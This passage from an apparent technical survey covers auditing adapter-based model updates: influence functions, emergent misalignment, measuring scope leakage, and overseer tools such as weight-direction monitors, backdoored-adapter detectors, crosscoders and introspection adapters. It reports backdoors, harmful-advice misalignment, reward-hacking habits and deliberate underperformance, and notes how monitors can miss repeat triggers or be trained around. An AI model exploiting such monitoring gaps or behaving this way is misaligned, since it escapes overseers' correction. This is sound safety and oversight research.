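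An operator with monthly modules can trace a fault to a smaller part of a month's data by retraining. Suppose one of the month's million examples causes the fault. The operator trains a temporary module on half of them. If the fault appears, the example is in that half; if not, it is in the other. Repeating this with the half that contains the example would find it in about 20 rounds. Each round uses half as much data as the one before, so the whole search would take less computation than the original training. The search fails if the fault needs examples from both halves, and it finds only one source if several examples could each cause the fault alone. A single example might also have a different effect in a much smaller training set.

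### Estimating the influence of one example

Influence functions try to avoid the retraining. They ask how the trained weights would shift if one example counted slightly more, and how that shift would alter a chosen behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give the standard formula for fine-tuning:

$$I_f(z)=-\nabla f^{\mathsf T}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on example $z$, and $\nabla f$ is how the behaviour $f$ changes with each weight. $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. One example can move the weights less in steeply curved directions, because moving them there quickly raises the loss on the other examples. Leaving out one of $N$ examples should change $f$ by about $-I_f(z)/N$.

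For a model with one weight, suppose $\nabla L(z)=-2$, $H=4$ and $\nabla f=3$. The influence is $-3\times\tfrac14\times(-2)=1.5$. With 1,000 training examples, leaving out $z$ should lower $f$ by about 0.0015.

For 7 billion weights, $H$ would have 49 billion billion entries, so practical methods such as EK-FAC and TRAK approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached the best weights for its data and that the change to that data is tiny. Neither assumption holds well when an operator deletes thousands of examples from a short fine-tuning run.

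### How often the estimates find the right documents

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested data attribution methods in cases where they knew which documents had taught the model a fact. They used LoRA to teach a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, that it could only have learned from the documents about them. They then checked how many of the $N$ documents about a fact appeared among a method's top $N$ results.

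Redundancy is a problem here too. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the source documents and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 documents per fact, the figures were below 10% and 45%. Low scores for individual documents are partly correct, since leaving out one of 50 should change little, but the methods also ranked unrelated documents above the real sources. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test question drove TRAK's figure almost to zero.

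The researchers traced much of the failure to how the methods score a document. Only a few of its tokens state the fact, and averaging over the whole text dilutes their effect on the score. The usual loss dilutes it further because it multiplies each token's gradient by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. Once the model has learned the fact and $p$ reaches 0.99, the most relevant token keeps only 1% of its weight. Removing that factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

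BM25, an ordinary keyword search, also did well throughout, because the invented names appeared in both the questions and the documents. *DataDignity* (2026) warns that such overlap makes many attribution tests too easy. Searching week two's data for the name of the unsafe security setting would be a sensible start, but a habit of flattery has no such name to search for.

### Checking an estimate by retraining

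The best check is to remove the suspected examples, train again and see whether the behaviour changes. Luo and colleagues did this with four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, studying whether a model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They either deleted the 2.5% of training examples that influence functions ranked as most helpful or most harmful to this behaviour, or doubled those examples' weight in training. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted.

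Rewriting the responses in the same examples worked much better than deleting the examples, and better than rewriting responses in randomly chosen examples. The rankings evidently found examples that had some bearing on the behaviour, even though they predicted the effect of deletion poorly. An operator may therefore do better to correct the highest-ranked examples than to delete them.

Such checks require a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) removed 50 examples one at a time from a set of only 1,024 text sequences and repeated the process with 50 random seeds to average out chance differences. That took 2,550 training runs of GPT2-small, a very small language model. Retraining for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* notes that researchers rely partly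 on indirect tests because of the computation required, such as testing whether the scores help select good training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues for judging attribution by its use in pretraining decisions, where its particular contribution is to explain why an example matters.

Isolation makes the direct check practical, because the operator has to retrain only one adapter. In the weekly example, they could correct the suspect documents, retrain week two's adapter from its recorded parent version with a few different seeds, and ask the same security questions again. If the fault remains, either week two's data contains another source of it or another module is also producing it.

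## How far a contained weight change spreads through behaviour

An operator who stores an update in an adapter knows which weights the update can change, but not which answers it can affect. Even if the operator trained the adapter only on questions about network security, the server adds the adapter's output to its calculations for every request, including requests for recipes and legal advice.

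### Why an adapter affects unrelated inputs

In a rank-16 adapter, the matrix $A$ responds to only 16 directions in the input $x$, and the adapter is sure to add nothing only if $x$ is at right angles to all of them. That almost never happens. If $x$ has 4,096 numbers and points in a random direction, the part of it that lies along those 16 directions has a typical length of

$$\sqrt{\frac{16}{4096}}=\frac{1}{16}$$

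of the whole. The effect on one matrix may be small, but it can build up over many layers. Ordinary training rewards the adapter for giving the right answers on its training examples and does nothing to make it inactive on other inputs.

Putting a weight change in experts or memory slots limits its spread somewhat, because the model uses them only for tokens that select them, while an adapter on the model's ordinary matrices applies to every token.

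### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every response contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example advising an unhappy spouse to hire a hitman. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned (harmful or contrary to what its developers intended), compared with none of the original model's. For GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

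This effect did not appear after training on secure code, or after training on the same insecure code in examples where the user had explicitly asked for it, such as for teaching. The researchers therefore suspect that the model responds to the intent the examples imply as well as to their content.

Training only an adapter does not prevent the change from spreading to unrelated behaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that rank-32 adapters trained on insecure code made Qwen models with 235 billion and 397 billion weights less aligned. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of prompts outside those subjects. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues produced broad misalignment in a 14-billion-weight model with a single rank-1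 adapter.

Models differ greatly in how susceptible they are. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained rank-32 adapters for eight models on 13 datasets chosen to cause the effect. They then tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination, on questions outside each dataset's subject. Their score is

$$\frac{r_1-r_0}{1-r_0},$$

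where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the shares of answers that show a behaviour before and after training. A rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. The average ran from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to size. Adapters trained on the same prompts with good answers scored close to zero, so the content of the bad answers was responsible.

These figures are rough because Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, which may account for part of its score. The eight questions that most earlier studies used can miss a change altogether. Across the models, training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions but raised the discrimination score by an average of 0.18.

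The spread is uneven but partly predictable. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the original model's internal signals on a test prompt with its average signals on the training prompts. The further apart they were, the less harmful the retrained model's answer tended to be (average rank correlation −0.73). Rewriting the training data in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the model's signals before training helped predict which questions it would later answer badly.

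An ordinary weekly update would contain a wider mixture of data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites other researchers' argument that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic stand-in for full training and that experiments should mix in harmless data.

### Declaring an update's scope in advance

Tests for emergent misalignment look for harmful answers. An operator may also want to know about unintended but harmless changes, especially where regulators accept updates based on a scope declared in advance. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026), a preprint from November, proposes a way to measure such changes.

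Before training, the developer writes down which inputs the update should affect, for example all medical questions, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of that declaration. This prevents the developer from redrawing the scope later to fit the results. After training, the operator runs the old and new models on the same inputs and counts the changed decisions. If $E$ is the declared scope and $d(x)$ is a model's decision on input $x$, the leakage is

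$$\lambda=P\big(d_{\text{new}}(x)\neq d_{\text{old}}(x)\ \big|\ x\notin E\big).$$

The measurement doesn't require known correct answers, so the operator can use real, unlabelled traffic. Improvements outside the scope also count as leakage, because the measurement is of where the update changed behaviour, not whether the change helped.

Usama and Qadir used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains as their traffic. They took the model's decision to be the answer letter it gave the highest probability. They set aside 70% of the questions for testing and trained rank-16 adapters, mainly for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

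### A medical update that changed other answers

One adapter learned from 2,000 medical exam questions. On Qwen, it raised medical accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. It changed 22.1% of decisions on medical questions and 9.9% of decisions on everything else. Medical questions made up 18.4% of the traffic, so the share of changed decisions that fell inside the declared scope was

$$\frac{0.184\times 0.221}{0.184\times 0.221+0.816\times 0.099}\approx 33.5\%.$$

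If the changes had spread evenly over all questions, the share would have been 18.4%. The update was only about twice as likely to change a medical answer as any other.

An operator watching average accuracy would have seen nothing wrong, because accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points. The published percentages imply the following changes for every 1,000 non-medical questions:

| Old answer to new answer | Questions |
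|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 44 |
| Right to wrong | 33 |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 22 |
| No change | 901 |

Across the medical, legal and policy updates on the two models, only about 7% to 36% of changed decisions fell inside the declared scope. The policy update taught the model to file science and technology news under business. The updated model did this for about 83% of the relevant articles. However, roughly 90% of its changed decisions did not involve classifying news, and its accuracy outside the scope fell by about 11 points.

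Much of that damage came from a flaw in the training data. The options were always in the same order, with business as C and science and technology as D. The model learned to prefer C to D on unrelated questions, and more than 80% of the changes outside the scope were to C. Shuffling the options lowered leakage from 21.8% to 7.9% on Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% on Llama, and preserved the intended change. These lower figures are a better guide to how much a carefully prepared update would leak.

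### Near ties and numerical noise

The medical and legal updates mostly changed decisions in which the old model had only slightly preferred one option. They changed the answer 50% to 60% of the time when two options were almost tied, but less than 1% of the time when the old model strongly preferred one.

Usama and Qadir found that a question's subject barely helped predict leakage. They asked a language model how well each question matched the declared scope, and separately measured the question's similarity to the training data. Neither score was much better than chance at predicting which decisions outside the scope would change. Li, Dai and colleagues, whose results seem to contradict this, measured a different outcome. They scored how harmful a model's answers to open-ended questions were after training on harmful or insecure examples. Usama and Qadir counted changed answers to multiple-choice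 questions, and such a change may reflect only a near tie between options. In three of Li, Dai and colleagues' four datasets, open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data, so the openness of a prompt may explain part of the correlation they found.

A short trial run was a much better predictor. Usama and Qadir trained a pilot version of each update for a quarter of the usual steps, and the decisions it changed usually indicated which ones the full update would change. But a developer would have had to widen the declared scope to between 19% and 40% of all traffic to bring leakage down to 5%.

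When two options are nearly tied, a model's decision can also change without any weight update, because servers process requests in batches and a different batch size can alter the low-precision arithmetic enough to reverse it. Running the unchanged model with different batches altered 0.71% of decisions on Qwen and 0.95% on Llama. Leakage below that level is indistinguishable from numerical noise. The Qwen medical update's leakage was 9.9%, 14 times the Qwen noise level.

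### Full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and edits

If confining the weights also confined behaviour, full fine-tuning should leak more than LoRA. Whether it did depended on the learning rate:

| Training method | Qwen, medical | Qwen, policy | Llama, medical | Llama, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9.9% | 21.8% | 15.9% | 30.5% |
| Full fine-tuning, rate 0.000001 | 6.1% | 15.4% | 12.8% | 22.7% |
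| Full fine-tuning, rate 0.00001 | 12.7% | 38.3% | 24.1% | 71.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.0% | 19.7% | 13.8% | 27.3% |

At the lower rate, full fine-tuning leaked less than LoRA in every case and achieved about the same policy change. The reinforcement learning runs trained an adapter by rewarding the desired answer letter. They leaked less than supervised LoRA in all eight matched comparisons, but results varied a lot between runs. A second run of the Qwen policy update leaked 8.6%.

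Usama and Qadir also trained models by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems in writing. On the 7- and 8-billion-weight models, leakage on multiple-choice questions was at most 2.0%. Those models already solved most of the problems and improved by less than 2 points, so they learned little from the updates. A 1.5-billion-weight model improved by 8.1 points. Its multiple-choice leakage was only 3.4%, but it gave substantively different answers to 36.3% of unrelated free-response factual questions, whereas rebatching alone changed 5.9% of answers.

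The most extreme result came from a knowledge edit, in which an adapter trained on 400 deliberately false facts changed 98.1% of Qwen's decisions outside the edited facts. Because the model had originally rejected every training answer, it learned to avoid whichever answer it would otherwise have chosen. Adding 400 true facts to the training lowered the share of changed decisions to 12.1%. MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which calculate edits to particular weight matrices, changed 2.4% to 3.6% of decisions outside the edited facts on Qwen and 7.7% to 18.2% on Llama.

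### Output change matters more than the number of weights

Updates that changed the model's output probabilities more on inputs outside the scope also tended to leak more. Across 256 trained versions, covering all these methods and six models, the rank correlation between leakage and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old model was 0.94.

The mathematics explains part of this. Let $g$ be the gap between the old model's probabilities for its two favourite options. An update can change the decision only if the divergence on that question is at least

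$$\frac{g^2}{2}.$$

If the old model gave two options probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, a divergence of 0.0008 between the old and new models could be enough to change which option is favoured. If the old probabilities were 0.90 and 0.10, the change would take a divergence of at least 0.32, which is 400 times as much.

Some correlation was inevitable, since both measures use the same answer-letter probabilities. More usefully, the correlation held within each training method, including methods that change every weight. It also agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that output change predicts forgetting better than the size of the weight change does, so an operator can't infer low leakage from an adapter's small size.

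The location of an update may still matter despite this result. Usama and Qadir did not test updates to experts or memory slots, which many inputs bypass. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B may have resisted misalignment because, in 48 of its 64 layers, their adapters did not modify the component that mixes information between tokens.

An operator can limit leakage from a separate adapter by switching it on only for requests within its scope, which isn't possible with a merged update. Usama and Qadir used a language model to identify those requests, and this eliminated leakage on every request sent to the old model. But the language model recognized only 63% to 77% of in-scope requests, and the operator would have lost 10% to 25% of the intended change.

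### Anchoring an update to the old model

Anchoring reduces leakage during training. At each step, the developer gives both models a batch of ordinary prompts and penalizes the new one for departing from the old one's answer probabilities:

$$\text{loss}=\text{loss on the new task}+\beta\times\text{average KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}})$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The prompts need no correct answers because the old model supplies the target. The technique is established, and LoRA training with it still produces an ordinary adapter that an operator can remove.

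With $\beta=10$, leakage on Qwen fell from 9.9% to 1.4% for the medical update and from 21.8% to 1.1% for the policy update. On Llama, it fell from 15.9% to 2.5% and from 30.5% to 2.0%, respectively. The policy change itself stayed almost the same. With a weaker penalty, anchoring also reduced leakage from the option-shuffled policy update about fourfold, so the benefit did not come only from correcting the preference for C. On a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, anchoring reduced leakage from 7–15% to less than 3%.

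More familiar remedies did worse than anchoring. Reducing the policy adapter to a quarter of its strength cut the intended change by about half and still left noticeable leakage. Penalizing changes on general chat text hardly helped. The anchoring prompts must have the same format as the traffic the operator wants to protect, but their topic matters less. With full fine-tuning, anchoring worked well only at a very low learning rate, and a Mistral model still leaked too much under most settings.

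Anchoring can reduce how much the model learns. On a larger set of medical questions, the ordinary Qwen adapter gained 2.8 points and the anchored versions gained 1.5 to 2.2. On a medical exam that none of the models had seen, the gains were 3.1 to 3.8 points without anchoring and 1.2 to 2.6 with it. Anchoring did not reduce Llama's medical gain. It also suppresses useful changes outside the update's intended scope, such as the 1.1-point improvement in Qwen's non-medical accuracy.

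### What it takes to certify low leakage

Suppose an operator wants evidence that leakage is below 2%. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of seeing no changes in 149 randomly chosen questions outside the scope would be

$$0.98^{149}\approx 4.9\%.$$

An operator who sees no changes in 149 questions can rule out leakage of 2% or more with about 95% confidence. Real updates change some decisions, so testing them requires larger samples.

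This calculation works only if the operator fixes the sample size beforehand. An operator who keeps checking the result and stops as soon as it looks good will sometimes stop when it looks good only by chance. In simulations with a true leakage of exactly 2%, repeated use of a standard test wrongly certified 33% of updates. Usama and Qadir use sequential tests, which allow continuous checking and wrongly certified at most 3.3%. These tests need a slightly larger sample, at least 172 questions when nothing changes.

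No ordinary LoRA update passed even a 5% limit, but six anchored medical, legal and policy updates passed it after 200 to 1,750 questions. They passed again when the researchers retrained them and tested them on 11,951 questions held back until the end, although one needed a different $\beta$.

A 5% limit is still loose. For a service that makes a million decisions a day outside the scope, the limit would allow 50,000 of them to change. The limits also add up over successive updates. Five weekly updates, each certified at 5%, guarantee only that at most 25% of decisions outside all the declared scopes have changed, and after 20 updates the combined limit reaches 100%. In a test of four successive updates, the actual change was 4.3% on Qwen and 5.8% on Llama with anchoring, compared with 19.0% and 41.1% without it.

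An average can also hide severe damage to a small group of inputs. After anchoring, the update trained only on false facts leaked 5.3% overall on Qwen but changed about 90% of answers about entities related to the edited ones. An operator should separately test any group of inputs that matters.

### Why open-ended chat defeats the test

The certificates carried over fairly well to written answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Anchored updates changed 1.6% to 3.4% of these answers, compared with 9.1% to 35.2% for ordinary updates.

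The results were different for open-ended chat, where Usama and Qadir gave each version 2,000 prompts and had another language model judge whether the substance of the response had changed. Running the unchanged model with different batching changed the substance of 21.4% of Qwen's responses and 11.4% of Llama's. A tiny numerical difference can change one word, and every later word depends on the words before it.

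| Version | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model, different batches | 21.4% | 11.4% |
| Tiny random adapter | 23.2% | 27.6% |
| Ordinary updates | 40.3% to 45.1% | 44.6% to 51.3% |
| Anchored updates | 23.3% to 28.5% | 27.6% to 39.5% |

Anchoring clearly helped, but no version could meet even a 10% limit, because the unchanged model exceeded it too. The figures also depend on a judge whose error rate the researchers did not check against human ratings. Running both versions with identical batches removes one source of noise, but the tiny random adapter shows that long responses are very sensitive to any change in the weights.

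Emergent misalignment usually appears in open-ended answers, so a low leakage figure on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that an update has not caused it. The study also tested only small, single-purpose updates, using benchmark questions in one format. Its results may not extend to large updates that combine many tasks, or to real traffic that changes over time.

### Other tests of one version against another

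*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) tests whether an update has reduced accuracy. It uses McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. In the Qwen medical update, 33 non-medical answers per thousand became wrong and 44 became right, so the test would find no deterioration. The test requires questions with known correct answers, and it can't detect changes that cancel out.

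Another approach limits the share of all decisions that an update can change, whatever their subject. This would reject many useful updates. The medical update's changes on medical questions alone affected 4.1% of traffic, so it would have failed a 2% limit even with no leakage.

Users of a commercial service usually can't compare two versions side by side. For them, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes B3IT, a cheap test of whether the model has changed at all. At the lowest temperature setting, a model chooses only among the tokens tied for most likely. If the model produces a token that the earlier version never produced on the same prompt, or stops producing one that it did, the test can report a change. It could reveal an unannounced update, but not whether the update stayed within its scope.

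For longer responses, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) recommends comparing many sampled outputs, since a difference between two single responses may be chance. The paper studies changes to the prompt, but an operator could apply the same reasoning to changes in the weights. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method that can reveal changes nobody thought to test for. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and proposes a difference between the versions. The method then tests that proposal on new prompts, correcting for the number of proposals to limit false findings.

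Choosing a sensible baseline is difficult for all these methods. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) counts an increase in misaligned answers only if it is statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. For chat, Usama and Qadir suggest certifying only change that exceeds what a tiny perturbation of the weights produces, but they have not yet developed such a test.

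## What a separable update tells an overseer

An adapter file records every change an update made to the weights, but an overseer could read every number in it without learning that the model now recommends an unsafe security setting. Researchers have developed several ways to turn such a record into a description of behaviour. Most need only the models from before and after the update, so they also work on dense updates.

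### Why an adapter's inner numbers have no fixed meaning

Everything a rank-16 adapter adds to a matrix's output depends on the 16 numbers to which it first reduces its input, so those numbers look like a natural place to start. But *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) points out that adapters with quite different inner numbers can have identical effects. For any invertible matrix $M$ with 16 rows and 16 columns,

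$$BA=(BM^{-1})(MA).$$

Replacing $A$ with $MA$ and $B$ with $BM^{-1}$ mixes the 16 numbers together but leaves the model's answers unchanged. So even if one of the numbers seemed to respond only to questions about passwords, an equivalent adapter might have no number that does.

Multiplying out $BA$ removes the ambiguity but leaves an ordinary weight delta, which an auditor could equally compute for a dense update.

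### The main directions of a delta

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from such a table. They apply singular value decomposition to the deltas of two matrices in each layer, which add the attention and feedforward results to the model's internal signal. They keep the 20 strongest output directions from each delta, or 1,280 in a 32-layer model, and expect these directions to correspond to the behaviours that the update taught.

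Their monitor then measures how closely the signal at each token aligns with each direction, and records the highest and lowest values in ordinary traffic. It flags any input that produces a value outside this range, then widens the range to include that value.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors, which made them comply with harmful requests only when the input contained a secret trigger. They tried nine combinations of trigger and training method, including LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In eight of them, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered conversations and less than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth it flagged 67% of triggered conversations, apparently because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary traffic. The monitor did much better in a rerun with other trigger words.

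The low rate of false alarms follows partly from the design. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the $n$th one sets a new maximum in a given direction is $1/n$, and the chance of a new minimum is the same. With $t$ directions,

$$\text{false alarm rate}\le\frac{2t}{n}.$$

For 1,280 directions, the formula guarantees a rate of 1% or less after 256,000 inputs. But the same rule may miss an attacker's second use of a trigger, because the first use widens the range. The published detection rates are for first use. An operator should therefore have someone review a flagged input before it widens the range.

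The method is much weaker at finding a backdoor before release, which is when an overseer would rather find it. To audit a model, Zhong and Raghunathan run a large collection of conversations through it and look at the ones that produce the most extreme values in each direction. The audit can't reveal a trigger that none of the conversations contains.

The audit can reveal habits that show up in ordinary use. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through instruction-trained versions of OLMo, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and had another language model describe what the extreme conversations had in common. Qwen had 26 directions that involved emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. On prompts where emoji would be suitable, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

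This evidence is useful because companies and institutes trained these models on broad data mixtures for release. The counts are rough, however, since OLMo had fewer emoji directions than Llama but used emoji more often. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the examples sampled from OLMo's training data, yet no direction was identified as political. Mathematics made up 4.8% to 7.7% of the examples but only 1.5% of the directions. Zhong and Raghunathan reply that training on a subject does not always change behaviour, and note that OLMo remained poor at mathematics. Their explanation is plausible for mathematics but harder to judge for politics.

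### Screening adapters without running them

Public repositories hold thousands of adapters, and nobody can test each one for an unknown trigger. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces an adapter to 20 numbers, five for each of four kinds of attention matrix, which summarize how its delta is spread over different directions. A simple classifier trained on these numbers separated backdoored adapters from clean ones with 100% accuracy in three model families. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation in a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, using the size of the deltas.

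In both cases the researchers tested the detector on their own collection of adapters. Perfect scores on those adapters may partly reflect how they trained the backdoors, and an attacker who knew about the detector could train differently. Even a small error rate would matter. If one adapter in 1,000 had a backdoor and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones, about ten of every eleven alarms would be false. The overseer also can't learn from the verdict what the backdoor does.

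### Comparing the two models' internal signals

Another approach is to run the same text through both models and look at how their internal signals differ. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used 10,000 passages of random web text that had nothing to do with the update. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original model's signal from the updated model's at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the differences over all the passages:

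$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{\text{passages}}\left(h_j^{\text{new}}-h_j^{\text{old}}\right)$$

To read the resulting vectors, they inserted each one into a short prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and noted which words came out. They also added each vector to the model's activations while it answered ordinary questions. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the first method produced words such as "stocks" and "investing". With the second, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced a pitch for high-growth shares.

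Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With five chances to question the models, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent without the results could ask 50 questions but identified the subject for only 39%. When graded on details, the agent with the results scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

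A single average vector can miss changes that appear only in some contexts. Crosscoders look for many separate changes at once. A crosscoder is a small network trained on the signals of both models, which it rebuilds from a shared list of features:

$$h^{\text{old}}\approx\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{\text{old}},\qquad h^{\text{new}}\approx\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{\text{new}}$$

The number $f_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present in the text, and the two vectors $d_i$, one for each model, are how the models represent that feature. Only a few features may be active at a time, which encourages each one to stand for a recognizable concept. A feature whose vector is near zero in the old model and large in the new one looks like something the update added.

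Early crosscoders could make a concept present in both models look new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) traces this problem to the penalty they used to keep most features inactive. The paper replaces the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest features in each batch, and finds features specific to the chat-trained model, including some for false information, personal questions and different reasons to refuse a request. Since chat training is a broad update, this is some of the better evidence that crosscoders can work on realistic changes.

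A crosscoder may miss a small update because it uses nearly all its features to represent what the two models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves some features for the differences. It found features behind the planted behaviour in all ten test models, compared with six for an earlier variant and four or five for BatchTopK crosscoders. A feature counted only if strengthening or weakening it affected the behaviour.

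Overseers should be careful with tools trained only on the original model. A sparse autoencoder, which builds a list of features for a single model, may have no entry for something an adapter adds. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) found that an existing autoencoder reconstructed an adapted model's signals badly, and it proposes training another on the difference the adapter makes.

### How mixed training data weakens the traces

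The 33 models in Minder and colleagues' experiment had each learned one narrow thing. Some were trained on 40,000 documents about a single set of invented facts. Because every document shared a subject, the model could do better in training by making that subject more likely everywhere, even at the start of an unrelated text. When the researchers removed the average difference from the model's signals, its predictions got worse on the training documents. In two of three models they got better on ordinary text, which suggests that the trace was a form of overfitting.

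Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the trace, and one ordinary text for every ten documents was enough to weaken it substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agent no longer averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general subject. One Llama model also learned the invented facts less well from the mixture, but the loss was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. An update can therefore keep much of its effect on behaviour while the evidence that is easiest to find weakens.

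Minder and colleagues also examined broader updates and found that chat training left little or no readable trace, while training on a professional field left a partial one. They warn that models with one planted behaviour may be unrealistic stand-ins for ordinary training, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when building them. A weekly update made from many sources would probably resemble their mixed cases, and so be harder to read than their 91% success rate implies.

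Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, agree that many test models are unrealistic, but advise against arbitrarily adding chat data. In one public collection, models trained with added chat data gave worse general answers and reasoned in a less natural style. Wang and colleagues instead recommend training with DPO and then scaling the adapter down, which moves the model part of the way back to the original. Minder and colleagues mixed in raw web text rather than chat data, so the two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to.

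Their results also suggest that narrow training doesn't always make an overseer's job easier. They tested the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate signals into likely words. Across 19 models with planted quirks, it worked better on the models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Crude training may leave an obvious average difference and still damage the signals that another tool relies on. A tool's score on planted behaviours could therefore be too high or too low.

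### Training a model to describe its own update

Overseers would find a sentence describing an update more useful than a list of directions. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that makes an updated model describe what the update changed.

The researchers made 4,760 small updates to the same base model. Each taught the model to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only when the user's message began with a certain three-digit code. They then trained a single rank-16 adapter on 4,660 of these updates. At each step, they attached the adapter to one of the updated models, asked "What topic were you trained on?", and rewarded the right answer. They hoped the adapter would learn a general skill rather than a list of topics.

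On the 100 updates held back for testing, a 4-billion-weight Qwen model's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The model didn't need to see the secret code to give these answers. The adapter was trained only on rank-1 updates, but it also worked on updates that changed every weight. It did this well on a Gemma model and less well on Qwen. The method therefore doesn't require the update to be isolated.

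The method has two serious limits. First, when Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret codes instead of the topics, it got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. They suggest that recovering a code may be inherently harder than revealing the behaviour it triggers, much as it is easier to see what a program can print than to find the password that makes it do so. They acknowledge that this is partly speculation. Second, an adapter trained on hidden topics was almost useless for describing updates made from news stories, and vice versa.

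In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much broader results with a larger model and more varied training. They used updates to the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 that taught a range of behaviours, including backdoors, harmful and harmless roles, and odd habits. In one group of 100 models, only 6% to 15% of the training examples showed the behaviour. After the initial training, they used DPO to make accurate reports more likely than invented ones.

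The adapter helped with several kinds of update it had not been trained on. Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher, and the adapter detected the missing refusals at least once in seven of them, but it did not reveal the cipher. Another model had learned 52 habits to exploit the scoring system used in its training. The adapter revealed 16 of these habits, but never the aim that connected them.

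The adapter's main weakness is false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues say that it often reports behaviours from its own training when a model has none of them. For two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, 33.0% of its reports mentioned underperformance, compared with 15.8% for models with other faults. If one update in ten had taught this behaviour, a single report of it would be right about 19% of the time. An overseer would need to compare how often the adapter reports the behaviour for a new update with how often it does so for updates already known to be sound.

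When Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter on more harmless updates, the share of correct reports on one group of misaligned models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that so many harmless examples taught the adapter not to report harmful behaviour.

### Side effects nobody planted

In all these tests, the researchers knew what each update was supposed to teach. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) instead studied 213 adapted models that other people had published for their own purposes. They gave these models 1,523 prompts from safety tests and scored how far each response complied with a harmful request. In each of 13 categories, such as violence and cybercrime, they treated the change from the base model's score as the correct answer.

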